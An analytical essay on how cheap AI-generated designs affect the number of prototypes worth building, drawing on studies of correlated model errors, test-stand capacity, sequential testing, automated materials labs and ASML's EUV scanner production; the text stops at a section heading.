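*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a rather low standard, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, including to people.

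Kim found that more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. If the same is true of engineering, better AI will make fewer mistakes, but those that remain will more often appear in all its designs and in its competitors' designs. In code, however, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Both results can be right, because Kim measured whether models gave the same wrong answer and Nogueira and colleagues measured whether programs failed the same tests. It is unclear which result applies better to hardware.

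In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied how varied models' answers were, regardless of whether they were correct. They gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They then scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82.

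In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to the same request are bound to resemble each other. Even among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32% scored above 0.8 for similarity. The original pairs did so two to three times as often. This suggests that some real sameness remains, but nobody had collected human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, with 15 newer models. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river, and the rest made many rarer comparisons. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

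The rarer designs matter for prototyping. If 80 of 100 designs use the same idea and the rest use ten others, the toolmaker can build one design for each idea and ignore the copies. It can't do this if the model never produces the alternatives, or if the screening software discards them because they look unusual.

### Studies of engineering designs

The most relevant study is *Exploring the Capabilities of Large Language Models for Generating Diverse Design Solutions* (2024), which compared 4,000 LLM-generated solutions to five design problems with 100 solutions per problem from members of the public. The LLM solutions were generated using eight types of prompt and eight combinations of model settings. The human solutions were more diverse on every problem, although for some problems the two groups were not clearly separate. The models are now old, and the solutions were short texts, so the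 result may not apply to the detailed CAD files that current AI can produce.

Working with AI can also make human designers' ideas less varied. *FocusGen* (2026) summarises an experiment by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues in which people who used AI image generators produced fewer and less varied ideas than people who used traditional sources of inspiration. It also describes a finding by Doshi and Hauser that access to a language model improved individuals' creative work but made different people's work more alike. If a company's ten engineers all consult the same model, they may therefore produce fewer independent designs than before, even if each design is better.

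No study appears to have built a large set of AI-generated machines and counted how many failed for the same reason. The closest physical evidence comes from protein design, where antibodies from the program Chai-2 tended to fail together on the hard targets. Overall, 16% of its designs worked, but only half of the targets got a working antibody. Those rates are almost exactly what one would expect if the program could not handle half of the targets at all and each design for the others had a 32% chance of working. The real targets surely differ more gradually in difficulty, but the pattern is close to that of the light source with a 50% chance of a shared flaw. Claude's small proteins had at least one success for 14 targets in 15, so it may become much rarer for whole sets of designs to fail as the software improves, at least for easier kinds of protein.

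### Looking for variety on purpose

A company can try to avoid a shared flaw by building designs of different kinds. Suppose it can choose light sources from two families, one driven by a laser and the other by an electrical discharge. Each family has an independent 50% chance of a fatal flaw, and each branch has a 40% chance of working if its family is sound. Four branches are now worth building, two from each family. Together they have a 54% chance of success and an expected profit of €3.4 billion, about €1 billion more than the best plan with one family. The highest possible chance of success rises from 50% to 75%.

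A design that looks worse can be the better one to build. After three branches from the first family, a fourth would add €0.43 billion. A branch from a different family with only a 10% chance of success would add €0.61 billion, because it might work when all the others fail. A toolmaker that builds only the designs with the highest predicted scores would pass over this more valuable branch.

It is hard to find families whose flaws are independent. Asking the same model for different ideas is the cheapest method, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety of answers. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models can become fixated on their early ideas, much as people do, and that step-by-step prompting may interrupt this. But varied ideas can still fail together. When Nogueira and colleagues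 mixed prompts, including one that asked for unconventional solutions, the benefit of voting among five programs rose only from 42% to 44% of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently.

Using several models is more effective, raising the same figure from 24% to 44%, but it doesn't solve the problem. In Kim's two sets of multiple-choice questions, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only slightly more often than otherwise similar models from different companies, by about two percentage points in one set and seven in the other. When *IDEAFix* (2026) used prompts to make models' ideas more novel, models from different companies still converged on similar ideas, mostly about digital technology. A toolmaker should therefore count designs from three AI companies as more than one independent attempt but fewer than three.

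Using a different physical principle probably helps more, because it removes some causes of failure, as when a light source has no laser that could fail. This is an inference, because the available studies changed the model, the prompt or the programming language, but not the physics. Light sources with and without a laser could still both fail because of contamination that the company's requirements left out. A second simulator helps if it uses different assumptions, for example if it lets bolted joints move, but much less if both simulators use the same wrong handbook figure for the stiffness of titanium.

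AI may be more useful for exploring different operating principles than for producing more variants of one design. Pursuing a second principle used to require another team of specialists. If AI can do much of their work, a company could afford to design several kinds of light source. But each new kind may also need its own suppliers, tools and test equipment, which variants of one design can share, so cheap design removes only part of the extra cost of variety.

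Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers look for failures that could affect every part and change the designs to prevent them, rather than relying on independently produced designs to eliminate common flaws. The toolmaker could start by checking its own records to see how many past failures would also have ruined the alternatives it had considered. That would give it a rough beta-factor for its own work, which is more useful than a figure borrowed from another industry.

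### What one failure says about the rest

Correlated designs also have an advantage, because testing one provides information about the others. In *Sequential Testing of Product Designs* (Erat and Kavadias, 2008), the results of one test guide the choice of the next, and they are more useful for this when designs are similar. If bracket qualities have a correlation of 0.75 and the first bracket tests one standard deviation worse than expected, the toolmaker should lower its expectations for each of the others by three-quarters of a standard deviation. If the qualities were independent, it would learn nothing about the other brackets from the first test.

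For the light source, each failure makes the shared flaw more likely. After one failed branch, the chance of a flaw rises from 50% to 62.5%, and the next branch's chance of success falls from 20% to 15%. After four failures, the chance of success is below 5%, so a fifth branch would cost more than its expected return and the company should stop. If the branches were independent, each would have a 20% chance regardless of earlier failures, so those failures would give the company no reason to stop. Building up to four branches one at a time gives an expected profit of €2.8 billion, compared with €2.4 billion for building three at once, before subtracting the cost of delay.

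The company gains more if it can find out why the first branch failed. Suppose the first test always reveals whether the shared flaw is present. The company can then abandon the whole family if the flaw is present, or build five more branches if the first one failed for another reason. Its expected profit rises to €3.5 billion even if nobody can repair the flaw, but it has to wait for the first result.

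This reply to the problem of shared flaws is sound, but it supports testing one or two designs early and carefully, because the more one test reveals about the other designs, the fewer tests the company needs. Such a test also helps the toolmaker more in deciding whether to keep a family of brackets than in choosing the best bracket within it. The first test has to last long enough to reveal the flaw. If contamination ruins a light source after six months, a two-week test will not detect the problem, and the company may build five more machines with the same flaw.

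## Testing capacity and learning from one build to the next

A test long enough to reveal slow contamination occupies a test stand for months. If a company builds more light sources than it has stands, some have to wait, no matter how little they cost to design. *Test capacity*, the number of prototypes a company can measure and understand in a given time, therefore limits how many are worth building.

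### What it takes to test a machine

The toolmaker can shake a bracket on a vibration table in an afternoon, but a light source needs a test stand with power, cooling, vacuum pumps, shielding and instruments to measure its output. While technicians install the light source, they can't use the stand for anything else. The company can add stands, but for a large machine each one may be a separate construction project.

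Some faults appear within minutes, while others appear only after long use. Running more prototypes at once can shorten a test for random failures, but not a test for wear. Suppose the company wants to show with 95% confidence that a light source runs for at least 1,000 hours between failures on average. If failures occur at random, it needs about 3,000 hours of operation without a failure. That would take 18 weeks with one light source, or three weeks with six copies running together. But if a coating wears out after 2,000 hours, the three-week test will not reveal it, because each copy will have run for only 500 hours.

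Engineers also have to repeat measurements, because instruments and conditions vary. If two brackets differ by as much as the typical error of one measurement, the toolmaker needs about eight measurements of each bracket before the measured difference is twice the typical error in that difference. If the brackets differ by half as much, it needs about 32 of each.

After a test, somebody has to explain the result. A changed signal can come from the sample, from drift in the apparatus or from the measurement itself, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of laboratories where software chooses or carries out experiments. If a light source appears to grow dimmer, for example, the sensor may have failed.

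### Twelve light sources on four stands

Suppose each light source needs a year on a test stand and the company has four stands, so it can test four a year. If it builds twelve at once, eight have to wait and the last results arrive after three years. Three rounds of four also take three years, but the company can decide after each round whether to build the next.

Building in rounds saves money even if the engineers learn nothing from one round to the next. Building twelve light sources at once, at €0.5 billion each, costs €6 billion. If each has a 20% chance of success, a company that builds them in rounds of four and stops after the first success will build 6.3 on average, for about €3.2 billion. It gets its first working light source at the same time as a company that builds all twelve at once.

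If the engineers do learn something, the gap can be much larger. In the earlier case, there was a 50% chance that all the designs shared a fatal flaw, and each light source had a 40% chance of success without it. Building twelve at once gives just under a 50% chance of getting at least one that works. Building three rounds of four gives a 99% chance if the first round lets the engineers find and repair the flaw.

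This comparison assumes that the next four light sources are ready as soon as the stands are free. If redesigning and building them takes six months, and the company waits for the full results before it starts, the stands are idle for six months after each of the first two rounds, which adds a year to the total. The company could start on the next four halfway through each test, but it would have only half the results to learn from. AI that can redesign a light source overnight shortens this gap, so fast design gives the company some reason to build in smaller rounds.

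A capacity of four a year could also mean one test stand running three-month tests. In that case, building even two light sources at once saves no testing time, because the second has to wait for the first. Extra branches produce results sooner only up to the number that can be tested at the same time.

A company that saves money on design can spend it on more test stands. With twelve stands, all twelve results would arrive after one year. The extra stands are worthwhile if two years of delay would cost more than the eight additional stands and the light sources that the company might not have needed to build.

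### How many to test in each round

Loch and colleagues worked out how to divide a set of designs into rounds. In their basic model there are N candidates, exactly one of them is right, and a perfect test shows whether a candidate is the right one. Each test costs c, and each round costs a further d in delay, however many tests it contains. The team tests the most likely candidates first and stops when it finds the right one. The best number of rounds is

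n = ½ + √(¼ + 2cN / d)

rounded down, with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of N.

Suppose the toolmaker has twelve equally promising brackets. Each costs $10,000 to build and test, and each round of delay costs $20,000. The formula gives n = 4, but the fourth round would have no brackets in it, so the toolmaker should plan three rounds, of six, four and two brackets. The first is the largest because a success there avoids all later delay. The table shows what happens if the costs fall.

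| Cost per bracket | Delay cost per round | Best rounds | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $20,000 | 6, then 4, then 2 | $117,000 |
| $5,000 | $20,000 | 8, then 4 | $73,000 |
| $5,000 | $10,000 | 6, then 4, then 2 | $58,000 |

Halving the cost of a bracket makes it worthwhile to test more of them in each round. But if the cost of delay also halves, for example because each round takes half as long, the best plan doesn't change, because it depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Loch and colleagues therefore warn that managers who look only at cheaper tests may draw the wrong conclusion, since faster tests favour testing designs one after another. In their model, testing everything at once is best only if one round of delay costs at least as much as testing all the candidates.

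Cheap AI design lowers the cost of each branch, which favours larger rounds, but AI also speeds up redesign and diagnosis, which shortens each round and favours smaller ones. Under this model, cheaper branches therefore need not lead to more parallel work, though the model doesn't determine which effect will be stronger for a particular machine.

It also has no limit on test capacity. If the toolmaker can test only four brackets per round, a first batch of eight takes two rounds to test. Under that limit, building eight brackets and then four is no faster than building three rounds of four. At $5,000 a bracket and $20,000 a round, it also has a higher expected cost, about $87,000 compared with $80,000.

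The model assumes that exactly one candidate is right, so it is a poor guide to how many designs AI should generate. In the model, extra candidates only make the right one harder to find, but in reality they might include a better one. Loch and colleagues leave the choice of N to future research. Their formula is more useful for deciding how to test a shortlist than how long to make it.

Real tests are also sometimes wrong. Suppose a test gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether a bracket is good or bad. If one of twelve brackets is right and the first one tested passes, it has only a 45% chance of being the right one. A second, independent pass raises the chance to 88%, and a third to 99%. Loch and colleagues reach different conclusions in the two versions of their paper about whether such errors favour parallel work, but poor tests do use up capacity because the team has to repeat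 them.

Dividing a machine into modules can save far more tests. If a light source has four modules with five possible designs each, the company can test 20 module designs separately instead of all 625 possible complete machines. Loch and colleagues find that the expected cost of testing rises exponentially with the number of parts if every part affects every other, but much more slowly if the parts are independent. They caution that the benefit shrinks a lot if even one function depends on all the parts. Heat and contamination can spread through a whole light source, so its engineers would still need to test the complete machine sometimes.

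### New prototypes or repeated tests

A team that can run five tests per round could test five new prototypes, or build fewer and retest its best earlier ones. *When Does Design Thinking Work?* (Kuraś, Michalski and colleagues, November 2026) simulates this choice. Each prototype combines up to 14 features, which gives 16,384 possible prototypes. The researchers know the true value of every one, but the simulated team sees only noisy test results. In each round, the team generates variants of its leading prototypes and builds those that look best on a rough estimate. After 60 rounds, it delivers the prototype it believes to be best.

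The researchers tried 24 settings, which combined three kinds of problem, four levels of test noise and two numbers of ideas per round. Using all five tests on new prototypes, so that nothing was tested twice, was the worst choice in 23 of the 24. Compared with the best choice, it lost between 1.3% and 11.5% of the highest possible value. One new prototype per round was best in 15 settings, two in five settings and three in four.

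In a related comparison, teams that never repeated a test found prototypes as good as other teams' but couldn't tell which ones they were. Having 15 ideas per round instead of five did not change how many were worth building. This result is closely related to the question of cheap designs and agrees with the earlier finding that a longer list of candidates hardly affects the number of prototypes. Using a rough estimate to choose which ideas to build helped more than switching to the best rival testing routine, which also supports screening.

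The simulation shows that, under its stated assumptions, noisy tests can also cause the optimiser's curse. The effect appeared in three very different kinds of artificial problem, so it probably affects real tools too. But the simulation can't establish that the toolmaker should build exactly one new bracket for every five tests.

The simulation's normal level of test noise was about twice the spread in quality among the prototypes, which Kuraś and colleagues consider fair for an early trial with a handful of users. Tests on a good vibration table are probably much more precise, and with the most precise tests, two or three new prototypes per round were best. But a new prototype in the simulation costs no more than repeating a test, while a new light source costs far more than another week with an old one, so repeated tests are more attractive than the results suggest.

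Kuraś and colleagues acknowledge that the largest simplification in their simulation is that a test returns only a number. A real test can also show why a prototype failed, which may suggest a better design. The simulation therefore undervalues the first test of a new prototype. For example, a toolmaker who sees a bracket crack at a weld doesn't need four more tests to know what to change.

### Hundreds of thousands of crystals to make

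In one case from materials science, computers produced candidates much faster than laboratories could test them. GNoME, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2023, predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable in theory. According to *AI4X Roadmap* (2025), DeepMind noted that making one such crystal can take months of experiments.

*Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) found that 17 of a larger set of 554,054 GNoME structures matched crystals that laboratories had recently made. This shows how small a part of a very long list researchers may test. It is not a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the other structures.

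The A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, seemed to offer a way to catch up. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Other researchers then re-examined the X-ray patterns and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They thought about two-thirds were probably known materials in which atoms of different elements were mixed at random, rather than arranged in the regular order that had been predicted. They found most of the rest already reported in the literature. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) recounts the dispute.

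The A-Lab's developers later corrected their paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues confirm 36 of the 40 reported successes and call the other four inconclusive. They explain that "new" meant new to their prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The robots worked for 17 days, and the argument about what they had made lasted about two years. The A-Lab greatly increased the number of compounds it could make, but the number that anyone could identify with confidence increased much less.

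Di Gianluca and colleagues also tried to make 34 compounds themselves, all listed in large databases as stable or nearly so. Eight formed in the predicted structure or a close alternative, but three of those were already known. Only three were new materials by the researchers' strictest standard. Success rates can vary widely with the type of compound. An earlier group made 15 of 16 compounds in a well-understood family, while another group made none of the 15 it tried elsewhere.

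Their work also shows which parts of a test AI can speed up. Anthropic's Claude helped write the analysis code, ran calculations to fit the X-ray patterns and searched the literature. Melting a sample took less than three minutes in total, but some samples then had to spend a week at 1,000 °C, which better software would not have shortened. For two alloys of aluminium, iron and cobalt, the X-rays could not show whether the predicted order was present, because iron and cobalt scatter them almost identically. The researchers would need a different measurement, however good their analysis.

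The failures were still useful. Eleven of the 34 compounds met three criteria that a computer can check in advance, and all eight successes were among them. If the researchers had applied these criteria first, they could have skipped 23 experiments without losing a success. They derived the criteria from the same data, so the criteria still need to be tested on new compounds. But a company gives up this kind of learning if it commits to all its prototypes at the start.

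### Automated laboratories

A widely reported study that seemed to show AI had already overcome these limits provides no evidence about prototypes. The study, by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, claimed that researchers at a large US company who used an AI tool produced 44% more new materials and 17% more product innovations, as The Decoder recounts. After an internal review, MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) stated that the university had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research.

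There is better evidence that automation can raise test capacity. *Infrastructure First* (2026) reports a system that can make up to 6,048 thin films a day, while a person in a conventional laboratory usually manages a few experiments. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology has a new platform for studying thousands of variants of materials for solar cells and similar devices, according to *Automated Lab Speeds Up Material Development*. A robotic platform described in SelectScience's *Robotic platform automates metal tests* heat-treats and tests metals, which is closer to the toolmaker's work. People still have to look after such machines, judging by the title of Sisson's (2026) article, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*.

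Thin films suit automation because a robot can make thousands by one process and measure them all in the same way, whereas twelve light sources may each need different pipes, mountings and controls. A robot that saves a day of installation would double the capacity of a stand where each test also lasts a day, but would barely increase it if each test lasts a year. Automation will therefore probably increase the number of metal samples and small parts that companies test long before it increases the number of complete machines they test.

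Xu and colleagues also argue that the number of experiments is a poor measure of progress in these laboratories. They distinguish between actions, valid experiments and confirmed claims, because a robot can complete a task correctly with a contaminated sample. If the toolmaker's laboratory goes from testing ten brackets a week to a thousand, but its engineers can explain only ten failures, its ability to choose the next design has increased by much less than a hundredfold.

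### Planning fewer tests and reading them faster

AI can also help explain failures. *Data-driven active learning approaches for accelerating materials discovery* (2026) describes how the A-Lab sorted its failed experiments by cause, such as a slow reaction, an ingredient that evaporated or an error in the original calculation. Sorting them is useful because each cause calls for a different response. A slow reaction might need more heat, while a wrong calculation means the laboratory should stop trying to make that compound.

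AI can also choose which test to run next. Many automated laboratories use Bayesian optimisation, a method that predicts the result of each possible experiment, estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and picks an experiment that looks promising or informative. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) describes the method as a way to learn from very few experiments, even when some fail.

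A 2023 paper in *Nature* suggests how much planning experiments can save. Keren Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research, which makes etching machines for chip factories, had engineers and algorithms compete to find settings for a simulated etching process at the lowest experimental cost. The engineers did better at the start and the algorithms did better near the target. When expert engineers began the work and an algorithm finished it, reaching the target cost half as much as with engineers alone. Today's AI may not need the engineers' help at the start, so this division of labour is probably out of date. The savings came from running fewer experiments, and the etching itself was no faster.

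Hur and Lee (2026), in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, propose an AI agent that would save on both planning and measurement by choosing the next experiments and deciding when a cheap measurement could replace an expensive one. For example, a quick hardness test can often predict a metal's strength, so the agent would order the slower strength test only when the prediction was uncertain. But the hardness test only presses on the surface, so it does not reveal hidden pores, which can make the metal break early. The proposal has no results yet, so it is evidence only of what researchers think AI could save.

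Hur and Lee also cite work in which AI read X-ray patterns about a hundred times faster than the standard method. But they cite a 2025 finding that AI agents often chose the same experiments when researchers replaced real experimental results with shuffled ones, which means the agents were not learning from the results. Newer models may be much better at this. In the stent project, GPT-6 Astra kept improving its design from one round of simulations to the next after a conventional optimiser had stopped.

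Faster analysis of test results mainly helps companies that use the lessons from one prototype to build the next. Suppose a light source runs on a test stand for 12 weeks and engineers then need six weeks to understand the results. If AI cuts those six weeks to three days, a company that waits for each lesson before its next test can go from about three tests a year to about four, leaving aside the time for building. A company with a queue of finished prototypes can start the next test while its engineers are still studying the last one, so its stand is busy all year and handles about four light sources with or without AI.

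To test more light sources on a busy stand, the company has to shorten the physical run. It could run the light source at a higher power so that it wears out sooner, although this might cause failures that would never happen in normal use. It could also stop a test early when the light source is likely to fail. Suppose 80% of light sources fail, and AI can identify a failing one from its sensor data after three weeks instead of 12. The average test then takes 4.8 weeks, and the stand's capacity rises from about four tests a year to almost 11.

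Ending tests early could be worthwhile even if the AI makes mistakes. If it also wrongly rejected a quarter of the good light sources, the company would still find about 1.8 working ones a year, compared with 0.9 if every test ran to the end. Ending tests early would not work for a flaw that shows no early signs, such as a coating that fails suddenly after ten weeks. But where failing machines do show early signs, AI can make more prototypes worth building by freeing the test stand sooner. The company would need about 12 light sources a year to keep the stand in use, up from four.

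## Chipmaking tools and the growth of compute in an AI takeoff

An EUV scanner uses extreme-ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on leading-edge chips. ASML is the only company that makes these machines (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026, *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*). TSMC and the large memory makers depend on them, so how quickly ASML can improve and build them affects how much compute AI developers can buy. The scanner is very different from the toolmaker's bracket, which makes it a hard test for the idea that cheap designs lead to many more prototypes.

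### What a prototype scanner costs

An engineer who develops AI models for a Samsung chip factory in the United States puts the price of a current scanner at about $300 million (roughly €260 million). That price includes ASML's profit, but a prototype needs parts that nobody has made before, so it could easily cost more than a production machine. The €0.5 billion per branch in the light source example is therefore plausible for a complete scanner and probably too high for a light source alone. ASML (2026) expected to spend around €1.2 billion on research and development in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, ten complete scanners at €0.5 billion each would cost slightly more than a year of the company's research and development.

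ASML built very few EUV scanners before it had one that chipmakers could use in production. In 2006 it delivered two prototypes, the Alpha Demo Tools, to research centres in Belgium and the United States. From 2010 it delivered six pre-production NXE:3100 machines. These eight machines represent only about two designs, because the machines of each model were essentially the same. The copies let chipmakers and researchers start developing their own processes on a real scanner, and they would need copies however cheap the design was.

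The small number of branches doesn't prove that fabrication was the limit, because design may have been a large share of the cost. Large teams spent years designing each model. If AI did all that work, the formulas for the best number of prototypes would give a higher number of complete scanners than ASML built. But each would still cost hundreds of millions of euros in parts, assembly and testing, and engineers can answer many of their questions about a new scanner without building a complete one.

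### Parts that engineers can vary separately

A scanner consists of *modules*, parts that engineers can build and test separately. The light source makes EUV light, and mirrors carry it to a patterned mask and then to the silicon wafer. Fast, precise stages move the mask and the wafer. The wafer is coated with resist, a light-sensitive chemical that isn't part of the scanner but determines how much light the scanner has to deliver.

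Resist is the easiest of these to test in many variants. Chemists can mix many formulations, coat a wafer with each and expose small patches of it. The work resembles drug screening, and cheap AI-generated candidates could plausibly lead to hundreds of tests. A resist that needs less light also speeds up scanners already in factories, although it may print rougher lines. ASML (2026) credits progress in resist, in particular, for letting its newest scanners aim for lines that repeat every 18 nanometres.

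The wafer stage is harder to vary, but engineers can test one on its own rig without EUV light. They can also run many versions of its control software on the same stage, so some variants cost almost nothing to build.

Mirrors are at the other extreme, and there are two reasons to build few variants of them. The first is their high cost. Zeiss, the German optics company that supplies them, has to polish each one with extraordinary precision, and a set may fit only one model of scanner. In Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), a July transcript, finance chief Roger Dassen explains that ASML will stop building an older model once it has used up the Zeiss optics for it. The second reason is that engineers understand the equations for light very well, so a simulation can probably rank mirror arrangements accurately.

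Suppose a new nozzle for the light source costs €1 million per variant, 60% of it for design, while a complete scanner costs €500 million, 20% of it for design. These shares are invented, and ASML doesn't publish the real ones. Under the Gumbel distribution, free design would multiply the number of nozzle variants worth building by 2.5, for example from ten to 25. It would multiply the number of scanner prototypes worth building by only 1.25, so a company that used to build two would build two or three. If design were also 60% of the scanner's cost, two prototypes would become five, and ASML would need five sets of mirrors and room to test five scanners.

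ASML can also combine the best nozzle, stage and control software in one scanner, much as AMD combined many improved blocks in one chip. Twenty-five nozzles may therefore lead to only one complete prototype, which engineers still need in order to see how the modules affect each other. Cheap designs will probably increase the number of module variants much more than the number of whole machines, though this is an inference from how scanners are built, and no study has measured it.

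### The 1,000-watt light source

ASML's recent work on the light source shows how much a company can achieve by working on one module. In current scanners, a laser hits each tin droplet twice, first to flatten it and then to turn it into a plasma that emits EUV light. According to heise online's *EUV Lithography*, ASML raised the power of this light from 600 to 1,000 watts by doubling the number of droplets to 100,000 a second and hitting each one three times. Van Gerven (2026), in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*, reports a smaller increase in the droplet rate, from 60,000 a second, and says ASML also used stronger laser pulses.

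Much of this involves variables that engineers can change on a single test source, such as the energy and timing of the pulses. If an AI proposed five hundred pulse sequences, the engineers would have reason to run many more experiments, but perhaps not to build even a second source. Time on the test source would limit how many experiments they could run. Some tests would also have to be long because splashes of tin dirty the chamber slowly, which was one reason EUV took years to become ready for production.

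ASML tested the source at its research site in San Diego in 2025. Michael Purvis, ASML's lead technologist for EUV light sources, told Reuters that the source could produce 1,000 watts under the conditions a customer would require. Yet chipmakers will wait about six years from the tests for the full benefit. heise online expects the technology to be ready for mass production by 2030, and ASML (2026) says in an April interview that its scanners will use it to process 330 wafers an hour in 2031.

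The rest of the scanner accounts for some of the delay. At 220 wafers an hour, a scanner spends 16.4 seconds on each wafer. Suppose it spends half that time exposing the wafer and the other half moving and measuring it. Raising the power from 600 to 1,000 watts cuts the exposure from 8.2 seconds to 4.9, which gives 275 wafers an hour. To reach 330, engineers must also cut the moving and measuring time from 8.2 seconds to six. The real split may differ, but heise online reports that the scanner must move its masks faster and withstand the higher power permanently.

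Building three more versions of the light source in 2025 would therefore hardly have moved the 2031 date forward, since ASML already had one that worked. An ASML spokesperson told van Gerven that no obstacles to industrialising it remained. Pursuing extra designs in parallel is more useful before any of them works, or as insurance against a flaw in the whole approach. Substrate, Tau Systems and xLight are working on alternative sources, according to van Gerven. xLight wants to use a particle accelerator, which needs no tin, so its source could still succeed if the tin-based approach had a fatal flaw.

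### From a working prototype to more chips

A prototype scanner produces no chips for sale. ASML has to turn it into a product it can build repeatedly, and then raise production. Chipmakers have to install the machines, adjust their processes and run wafers through the whole factory.

ASML's next standard model, the NXE:3800F, will process 260 wafers an hour, up from 230 for the current NXE:3800E. ASML plans to ship the first ones in 2027 and reach full volume in 2028. Deeper changes to the chipmaker's process take longer. High-NA scanners, whose optics collect light over a wider range of angles and so print finer detail, come from a programme that began more than ten years ago. By April 2026 they had processed over half a million wafers. In July, ASML announced that Intel was using them for some layers of a processor in volume production (*High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with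 first high-volume Logic product*, 2026). Samsung plans to follow in 2028 and TSMC around 2030, according to *ASML Holding NV* (2026), a results interview from October.

Even a perfect design that needed no prototype would take months to produce chips. The Samsung engineer estimates that assembling a scanner takes four to five months, or seven to nine including installation in the factory. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites industry figures from 2021 in which wafer fabrication takes about 12 weeks on average, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Together, these estimates imply about 10 to 14 months from the start of assembly to the first finished wafers. That excludes packaging the chips, tuning the process and waiting for parts. The engineer puts the lead time for a scanner at 12 to 18 months.

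AI has already made some of this work much faster. *Between Spark and Silicon* reports that NVIDIA, TSMC and Synopsys made certain mask calculations 40 to 60 times faster. Scanners and factories don't speed up by the same factor. The same work cites an industry analysis in which AI raised the throughput of factory equipment by about 3 to 5% in selected applications. A 4% gain across 300 scanners would add as much capacity as 12 extra scanners, and the chipmaker wouldn't have to wait for ASML to build them.

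Suppose that half of the six years from the light source to the finished scanner is engineering work and half is building and testing. If AI does the engineering ten times as fast, the six years become 3.3. If engineering accounts for only two of the six years, they become 4.2. Either would be a large improvement, but even infinitely fast engineering would still leave at least three years in the first case and four in the second, unless AI also changed how people build and test the machines.

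### How many scanners ASML can build

ASML expected to ship about 65 standard (low-NA) EUV scanners in 2026, up from 44 in 2025 according to Dolphin Research's notes on ASML's April results. In July, ASML planned to add 30% in 2027 and was investigating another 30% in 2028, which would mean about 85 and then 110 scanners. Sterling and Vifflin reported at the time that this might ease fears of a bottleneck, although customers had already booked nearly all EUV capacity through 2027.

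In the October results interview, chief executive Christophe Fouquet said that the planned increases of 30% in both years would not meet demand, and that ASML was looking for ways to expand further, especially from 2028. Some customers already wanted to order machines for 2029 and even 2030. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) adds that the company began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September.

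ASML has nevertheless increased its output faster than it recently planned. In April it aimed for at least 60 scanners in 2026 and at least 80 in 2027, and in July it raised both targets by about five. Fouquet says it could reach even the 110 by using its existing clean rooms better. This suggests that better planning can raise the output of a very complicated factory quite quickly, and AI could help with that planning.

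The number of scanners also understates the growth in capacity. Dassen expects the scanners shipped in 2027 to be 30% more numerous than those shipped in 2026 but to add about 45% more wafer capacity, because they will be faster on average. Chipmakers can also upgrade their existing scanners, and one upgrade raises the output of every NXE:3800E from 220 to 230 wafers an hour. ASML's revenue from servicing and upgrading installed machines reached €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, €400 million more than it had forecast, mainly because customers bought more upgrades. Upgrades are popular because they add capacity quickly and don't require a new building.

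### A better scanner one year earlier

Suppose chipmakers have 300 scanners and ASML adds 80 in the first year, 104 in the second and 135 in the third. These figures are invented, though the growth is close to ASML's plan. Each scanner built to a new design has twice the output of one built to the old design. The new design arrives in year three with ordinary development, but extra prototypes could bring it forward to year two. The table shows total capacity as the equivalent number of old-design scanners.

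| Capacity at the end of | Year one | Year two | Year three |
|---|---|---|---|
| New design arrives in year three | 380 | 484 | 754 |
| New design arrives in year two | 380 | 588 | 858 |
| Upgrade doubles all existing scanners in year two, new design arrives in year three | 380 | 968 | 1,238 |

Getting the design a year earlier raises capacity by 21% at the end of year two and by 14% at the end of year three. The advantage stays at 104 scanners' worth of output, so it becomes a smaller share of the total as chipmakers install more machines. At $300 million each, 104 scanners would cost about $31 billion, which would pay for dozens of prototypes if the prototypes did bring the design forward by a year.

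The upgrade raises capacity far more, doubling it at the end of year two and still leaving it 64% higher a year later. Improving every installed scanner by only about 21% would match the benefit of doubling the output of the year's new machines. The most valuable prototype may therefore be a module that fits into existing scanners, so it matters whether the 1,000-watt source will fit. TechSpot reports that the source is compatible with ASML's existing hardware architecture, but ASML could not confirm to heise online that it would offer it as an upgrade.

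The example's assumptions favor the new design. The NXE:3800F is only 13% faster than the upgraded current model, and getting an improvement of that size a year earlier would raise capacity by less than 3% at the end of year two. Production also takes time to switch to a new design. If only a quarter of the scanners shipped in the new design's first year use it, having it a year earlier in the example raises capacity by just 5% at the end of year two and 19% at the end of year three. Finally, more scanner capacity produces more chips only if the factory's other machines can keep up. For example, ASML's newest measuring system is 60% more productive than the previous one because chipmakers would otherwise run short of measuring capacity too.

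### What higher stakes do to the number of prototypes

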